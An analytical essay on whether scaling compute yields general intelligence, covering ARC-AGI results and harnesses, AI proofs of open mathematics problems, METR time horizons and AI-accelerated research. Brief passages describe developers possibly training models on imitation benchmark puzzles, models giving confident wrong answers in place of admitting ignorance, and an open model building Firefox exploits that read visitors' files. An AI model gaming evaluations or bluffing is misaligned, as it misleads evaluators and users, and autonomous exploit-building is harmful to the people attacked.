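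Some of the reply is now outdated. It dismissed AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős as mostly rapid searches through existing techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. But his conjecture about distances was already famous when AI disproved it, so a lack of attention can't explain that result. The reply's economic evidence was weak from the start. It cited 2023 estimates of which job tasks AI could do, and a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Businesses can be slow to adopt even a very capable system, so low economic returns don't show a lack of intelligence.

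The two sides also disagree about autonomy. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count the lack of persistent goals against current models. Chen and colleagues compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered when someone asked. No benchmark can settle this disagreement, because it is about what "intelligence" should mean. Researchers can, however, directly test whether a model can handle unfamiliar problems without specific preparation.

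## Tests on unfamiliar problems: the ARC-AGI series

Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation has since released two more. All three use abstract puzzles on coloured grids that people can solve without training, and the foundation keeps secret the puzzles it uses for official scores. In March 2026, the foundation stated on its website that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence".

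### Puzzles that models can't look up

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the first grid might contain several blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and the others are still empty. The solver then gets a new grid with outlines of other shapes and sizes, and has to produce the matching second grid with every cell correct.

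Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help, and each gives only a few examples, while pattern-matching needs thousands. The rules involve only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside, so general knowledge doesn't help either. Guessing is very unlikely to work, because the solver gets two attempts, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), and there are a billion ways to colour even a 3-by-3 grid with ten colours.

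ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first test and about five minutes for one from the second.

Both tests are less informative if a model has trained on similar puzzles, and the foundation found signs of this in its own logs. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stands for which colour. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC puzzles in training. A company can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something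 like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. A high score on either test is therefore weaker evidence that a model can handle novelty than it was in 2019.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. In one called tu93, the player has to get through something like a maze with guards and moving patrols, but isn't told this. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out from the results what the objects are, what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

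The designers banned letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. To keep the games novel, they also counted two as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The 110 secret ones are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

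### Four years of pretraining, then o3

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the best MMLU scores in the GPT series about doubled. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much compute at test time, it scored 87.5%. Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said people would have to update their intuitions about AI (quoted in Willison, 2024).

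The extra test-time compute cut o3's failures by about half, from 24.3% of the puzzles to 12.5%. The much larger gain, from 5% to 75.7% of puzzles solved, came with the change to a reasoning model. OpenAI had also included the public ARC puzzles in o3's training data, but that can't explain the whole gain, because contestants had been training systems on the same puzzles for years and scored lower. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20%, and the best contest entry in 2024 solved 53.5%.

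That 2020 winner used brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. It scored four times as high as GPT-4o did four years later. So did CompressARC, a small network that has no pretraining and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize puts its score at 20–34%. On these puzzles, then, pretraining on much of the internet had given GPT-4o no advantage over programs that had no pretraining.

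*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest "base LLMs" still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026, but it gives no figure. ARC Prize uses "base LLM" more broadly than usual. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* applies the term to general-purpose models that answer in one go without extended reasoning, even if they have had some post-training.

This is some of the best evidence against the strict reading of "alone". Pretraining compute grew enormously between GPT-3 and the models of early 2026, yet scores on these puzzles, which are easy for people, barely moved until the method changed. A supporter could answer that scores often stay near the floor for several orders of magnitude before they rise, as they did on MMLU, and that the move from 0% to 5% might be the start of such a rise. Nobody can rule that out. But six years of larger models have not produced that jump, and o3 showed a way to get one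 with far fewer resources.

Models with extended reasoning have since come close to perfect scores on both puzzle tests. On ARC Prize's results page, several have reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

For each level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the foundation compares the player's number of moves, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, which is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try:

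$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A player who needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and a player who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the easy opening level counts for a fifteenth of the total.

In March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored nearly 7%. So Opus 4.6 either failed most of the first levels or needed several times as many moves as a person.

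| Release of model or result | Model | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

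The Standard scores from October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on these scores but slightly behind it on the Provider Adapter scores.

### What a model remembers between moves

The main difference between the two columns is memory. In the Standard harness, a model reasons privately before each move, then writes a reply containing the move and any notes for later moves. The harness keeps the reply but discards the reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the reasoning, and when the record gets too long, it condenses the older part instead of dropping it (a step called compaction).

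OpenAI drew attention to the problem in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it could hardly play these small puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness made the model work out each game afresh at every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the model could keep its earlier thinking and older messages were compacted instead of deleted, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

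Chollet replied that such settings were fair as long as the developer hadn't designed them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them. The Decoder read this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Its headline that Sol had beaten Opus 5 wasn't justified, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the harder secret ones.

In the Standard harness, which does not keep the model's earlier thinking, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, which does keep it, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, including the one with no private reasoning. More thinking could partly make up for the lost memory, but it used many more tokens. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, keeping its earlier thinking cut the number of tokens by 49%, according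 to ARC Prize.

(One result looks odd. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning, at 35.2%, than with a little. Perhaps it did more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.)

These 37 points are evidence against treating the scores as a measure of compute, because the model stayed the same and used less compute. But the harness doesn't explain most of the progress since July. Astra without its memory scored 62.7% on the secret games, well above Sol's score with memory on the easier public games.

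The right score depends on the question. The Standard harness treats every company's model the same way, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to handle it. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer to me, because the human players could also remember their reasoning between moves.

Scores from harnesses built for these games deserve less weight. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a harness in which Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The models reached 99% on the public games without further training. This is impressive engineering, but a public score proves little, as the foundation had already shown by releasing a harness that gets 100% by replaying human solutions.

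In an earlier experiment, researchers designed harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Some of the intelligence in such a system comes from the people who designed it.

### Astra and the human players

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

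With the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of the levels and needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so this is a stronger result than beating the average player.

Leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, the foundation had predicted instead that an AI might solve a game but would still need much more trial and error than a person. That remains true of programs that try moves more or less blindly, such as the two best entries in a 2025 preview contest. They tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination, and scored 12.6% and 6.7%.

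Astra's notes give some idea of how. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where the objects were, how they affected one another and which steps it had planned. With a tool for running code, it went further in tu93 and wrote one program to find routes through the maze, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen. (The human players had no such tools, so the foundation doesn't compare those runs with theirs.)

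People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run on the 55 secret games used for outside models cost about $18,800, or $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. It also put the cost of the electricity a human brain would use at less than a tenth of a cent per game. The electricity comparison is biased in people's favor, because Astra's price has to cover chips and staff as well as power.

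The gap may not last. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a coding agent that scored 99% on the 25 public games in July for $400, or $16 a game. Those games are easier and the agent's harness was purpose-built, but the price is close to what the foundation paid a person.

### High scores on a few chips

The foundation's annual contest tightly limits hardware, which should keep scores low if high scores depend on using ever more compute on each puzzle. Entrants in the ARC-AGI-2 track get four modest Nvidia L4 chips for 12 hours, with no internet connection, to solve 240 secret puzzles. In the ARC-AGI-3 track, they get one chip for nine hours.

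The foundation announced the 2026 results on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Nine months earlier, the best commercial models, running in data centers, had scored below 1% on the same kind of game.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* makes it possible to estimate how little compute this is. Running Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the four L4s can produce about 21 million tokens in 12 hours. At two operations per parameter per token, that makes

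$$2\times(2.7\times10^{10})\times(2.1\times10^{7})\approx 1.1\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

for the entire test, or less than a two-hundred-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. There is room for about 62,000 tokens of working on each test grid, which is a long think but nothing like an exhaustive search.

So brute force at test time is a poor explanation of these scores. But the limits don't cover training, so entrants could start from models that other companies had trained at great expense and train them further on puzzles of the same kind. A cleaner test is a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, which scored 35.69% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It had less than 1% of the parameters of a typical large model and did better than the 2025 winner, though far worse than Chen's system.

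The teams disagree about where their gains came from. Tufa Labs won a mid-contest prize in June with a small open model that played by writing and running code. The team found that hand-made tools hurt performance, and it credited better base models and the ability to see the board as an image (ARC Prize, 2026), as Sutton would have expected. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards, and attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices working together.

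Method mattered a great deal. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes another ARC-AGI-3 entry that ran under the same limits and scored 16.53.

None of this refutes the case for compute, which doesn't require small systems to fail at particular puzzles. But it does mean that a high ARC score doesn't prove generality, since a contest system can earn one without being able to do much else.

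### Open models without special preparation

Most open-weight models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3 when nobody has adapted them to it. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. Some closed models also did poorly compared with Astra. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%.

The same DeepSeek model scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2. It is only four points behind GPT-6.2 on the oldest test but 94 points behind on the newest. Practice with the puzzle format would explain this pattern, since developers have had years to train on grid puzzles and only months to train on the games. The same pattern would also appear if exploring an unknown game takes an ability that the puzzles don't require. The harness may also account for some of the gap.

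Whatever the cause, open models evidently have more ability than these scores suggest. Frieder compressed an open Qwen model to fit on the contest's hardware and used it to build the system that scored 75.56. The model was capable of playing the games, but only with a good deal of human work.

### Novelty, and the foundation's reasons for caution

In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models work well only in fields where the underlying model has plenty of knowledge and answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning is "not bound by domain knowledge". Five months later, Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. This is strong evidence against the view that models descended from GPT-2 can't handle novelty at all.

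How much weight the result deserves depends on what OpenAI did between March and September. The foundation had warned that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games, and nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI did this. Google and Anthropic both passed 97% within ten weeks of Astra. Either a general advance in reasoning or preparation by all three companies for the same well-known test could explain this. Preparation helps less with the secret games because their mechanics are different, but every game shares the grid, the controls and the basic structure of levels. The results suggest that these models can learn new rules quickly in a format they may know well.

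The foundation declined to call Astra an AGI because the games have a narrow scope and fixed rules and goals. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so when models close one gap, the designers look for another.

A sceptic might say that each new test moves the goalposts, and the foundation openly describes the gap as a moving target by definition. The approach is reasonable as long as each test contains tasks that ordinary people can do and machines can't. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may not meet that condition. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. If most people couldn't solve those tasks either, a model's failure would be weak evidence that it falls short of general human intelligence.

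## Performance on open-ended work across fields

An open problem in mathematics is a harder test of invention than a puzzle game because nobody knows the answer yet. AI systems solved hundreds of these problems in 2026. Their record is more mixed in software, research and office work, where someone has to judge the quality of the result.

### Open problems in mathematics

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and Li(*x*) is the standard estimate of that number, then, leaving out a slowly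 growing factor,

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\lesssim x^{\theta}$$

where *θ* is an upper limit on the real part of any zero. Until October 2026, nobody had proved a limit below 1. That month an OpenAI model proved a limit of 7/8, in a 199-page paper that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe. The Riemann hypothesis gives 1/2, the lowest possible value. For primes up to 10^24, the limit on the error drops from about 10^21 to about 10^12.

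Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Because an expert and a model worked together, we can't tell whether Claude would have found the proof without him.

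The evidence from mathematics is broader than one famous proof. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying enough candidates, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results people achieved over the past decade.

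The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. Before then, estimates of the success rate were mostly guesses. In August, for example, a commenter at Understanding AI put Astra's rate at no more than 1–5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried.

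Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all the results. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much, the true price was about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That is still cheap, and it is hard to reconcile with a brute-force search of every possible proof. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so three hours would cover only a small fraction of them. The 7/8 result is an exception, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it and presumably spent much more.

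The proofs differ in how new their ideas are. The 7/8 paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called those solutions deeply creative. The same release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in the proof.

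A correct proof can still leave mathematicians unsatisfied. Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture in July. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that people could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas.

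Work on elliptic curves has been a more modest success. These are equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*, for which mathematicians seek solutions in fractions. A curve's rank is the number of independent families its solutions fall into. Raising the highest known rank from 28 to 29 took more than 18 years. In September, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, who both knew the field well, reached 30 and then 31 within days using an internal Claude model and a fairly simple prompt, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*.

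By November the record rank stood at 32. But the searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) treats the race as a sign of what AI still can't do. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and that deeper question doesn't give a model the small, checkable steps that a search for records does.

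### Software and AI research

To work out a model's time horizon, METR times people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time people need for a task, *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*.

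*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. METR's older estimate, a doubling every seven months, implies a little over threefold. An earlier essay, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, but no slowdown has appeared yet.

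The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was uncertain because METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed how long people would need for them, and the best models were close to completing the whole set. The November update added longer tasks, which should reduce this uncertainty.

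*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

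Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, its ability may not be improving steadily.

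Results also get worse when people, rather than a program, judge the code. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Data from inside the AI companies suggests even weaker performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gives September's best models a time horizon of about 27 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 at Google. These gaps are more than 130-fold, but the companies' figures aren't for the best model on the extrapolated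 trend. Comparing the same models narrows the gap to 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

That is still a very large gap. Some of it may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as described, an objection Naam takes up. An 80% horizon is sensitive to such tasks. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if one in five is impossible, it has to succeed at all the rest. The extrapolation is also indirect, because it converts scores on Epoch's capabilities index into METR's hours. Neither point seems likely to account for a factor of 33.

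METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. These findings are slightly inconsistent, though perhaps a design can be competent and still not worth using, but they suggest that judgment is improving.

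### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Even if models still lack judgment, they might help the people who build them. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether this was happening. They held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates, which compare the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

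| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimates also concern well-specified tasks, the kind on which models already do best.

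METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

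Speeding up researchers is easier than replacing them. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether leading models can automate AI research and development. Stewart (2026) sums up the answer as "not yet" in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

### Other professional work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a small research institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they have the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, which measures the common factor behind dozens of benchmarks.

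Routine computer work is going better. OpenAI reports that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer, to reach its 72.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task and scored 65.7%. (OpenAI simulated these times.)

When a software company publishes a security fix, attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw and target users who haven't installed the fix yet. In Epoch AI's offline experiments, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 found flaws this way in six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues say that, without human input, it built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The same approach failed on Chrome.

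There is much less evidence about physical work. According to Stewart, models have become much better at spotting mistakes in the assembly of IKEA furniture, but that is far from being able to assemble it.

### Confident wrong answers

A useful colleague also admits ignorance. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives models factual questions and calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

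$$H=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{refusals to answer}}$$

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly and declined the rest. A month earlier, the firm had measured rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model with a higher rate can still make fewer mistakes overall if it answers more questions correctly. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right and has a rate of 59% makes about 12 mistakes, while one that gets only 30 right and has a rate of 20% makes 14. Still, Astra gives wrong answers more often than it declines, and they sound as sure as its correct ones, so users have to check its answers.

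Scoring rules may be partly to blame. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

which is one half when *k* is 1. Training under a rule without that penalty would reward bluffing. Whatever the cause, the spread from 4% to 59% among leading models suggests that the habit depends heavily on choices by the developer. More ability evidently doesn't remove it.

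### Checkable answers or slow adoption

A model can prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for generations and still fall short at ordinary research work. One explanation is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade millions of attempts automatically. Proof checkers can do this for mathematics and tests can do it for code, but there is no comparable way to check whether a research direction is promising, and finding out may take years.

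If this explanation is right, models should do better on work that a program can mark, even within one field. Results in software fit this well. Models do best on METR's original tasks, worse when maintainers judge the code, and worse still on what employees ask for. Recent gains should also be concentrated where automatic marking is easy. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all centred on programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Epoch notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup, but there is only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

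Companies also choose which checkable fields to work on. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the software version. Programs can check answers in both fields, so checkability alone can't explain which company leads in each.

The other explanation is that the models are good enough but companies are slow to adapt. They have to reorganise work, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. On this view, the share stayed flat more because companies adapt slowly than because the models fall short.

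Slow adoption does not fully explain the models' shortcomings, which persist even when people give them real work and in organisations that use AI heavily. Epoch's staff gave the models real work and found the results below standard. OpenAI's employees face few obstacles to using OpenAI's models, yet the company reported in November that the models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

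However, slow adoption probably explains part of the profit figure. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that an organisation built around AI can benefit greatly from models that are far from perfect, at least in software and research. Price is becoming less of an obstacle for everyone else. Stewart cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. If adoption is the main problem, profits should rise over the next few years even if models stop improving, whereas if the main problem is the lack of a reliable way to mark work, they will rise mostly in fields where someone finds one.

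Both explanations mostly leave out memory. An employee who does a task badly in the first week has usually improved by the tenth, while a model starts each session without what it learned in the last one. Real jobs depend on a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which of two databases is out of date or what a particular manager means by "urgent". The lack of memory between sessions could also account for some of the gap at OpenAI and Google, but none of the published comparisons separates its effect from that of a lack of judgment.

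### How much of this is due to compute

The systems behind these results used very large amounts of compute, but they also had reinforcement learning, tools for running code and checking proofs, and people who chose the problems. OpenAI's ten mathematical results in August, for example, used both compute and human work. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten solutions took tokens worth about $2,000 at Sol's prices. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the same model's help. The $2,000 excludes the cost of training the model, which was many thousands of times larger, so the low price of the solutions doesn't show that compute was unimportant.

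These results don't directly support the strict reading of "alone", because nobody has published results for a base model on the same problems. METR's findings at Anthropic count against that reading if growth in training compute really doesn't explain why progress sped up. The findings fit the loose reading more easily, since the AI systems that help Anthropic's researchers also run on chips. But METR's data can't separate the contribution of those systems from that of the researchers' own choices about what to build, so anyone who credits the gains to compute would also have to credit it with those choices.

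## Expert surveys and forecasts checked against events

The most direct test of whether more compute is enough would be to train a far larger model by GPT-3's methods and see what it can do. Nobody outside the leading companies can run that test, so both sides appeal to experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Some of the experts' forecasts are now old enough to check against events.

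### The AAAI survey

Critics of scaling often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which ran it alongside a study of the field's future by a panel of 24 researchers (AAAI, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of the AAAI respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many people chose "very unlikely".

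The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer, and 55% answered on reasoning, 36% on the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the AGI questions drew a share in that range, the 76% is based on answers from about 150 to 260 people. Random error in a sample of that size is 5 to 7 percentage points, too small to overturn the majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, and AAAI warns about it in the chapter on embodied AI.

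Respondents could have read the survey's wording in different ways. TechSpot described the result as being about "adding more computing power and data to current AI models", which is close to the strict reading of "alone", but the survey's phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader. The first reasoning models came out while the study was running, from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and a respondent could reasonably have counted them as a current approach or as something new. Someone who expected AGI to need two more inventions of that size would have answered "unlikely", but might still accept the claim on the loose reading, which allows methods to improve in the ordinary way. Respondents may also have had different definitions of AGI in mind, since the field has not agreed on one, as The Decoder notes in its report on the study.

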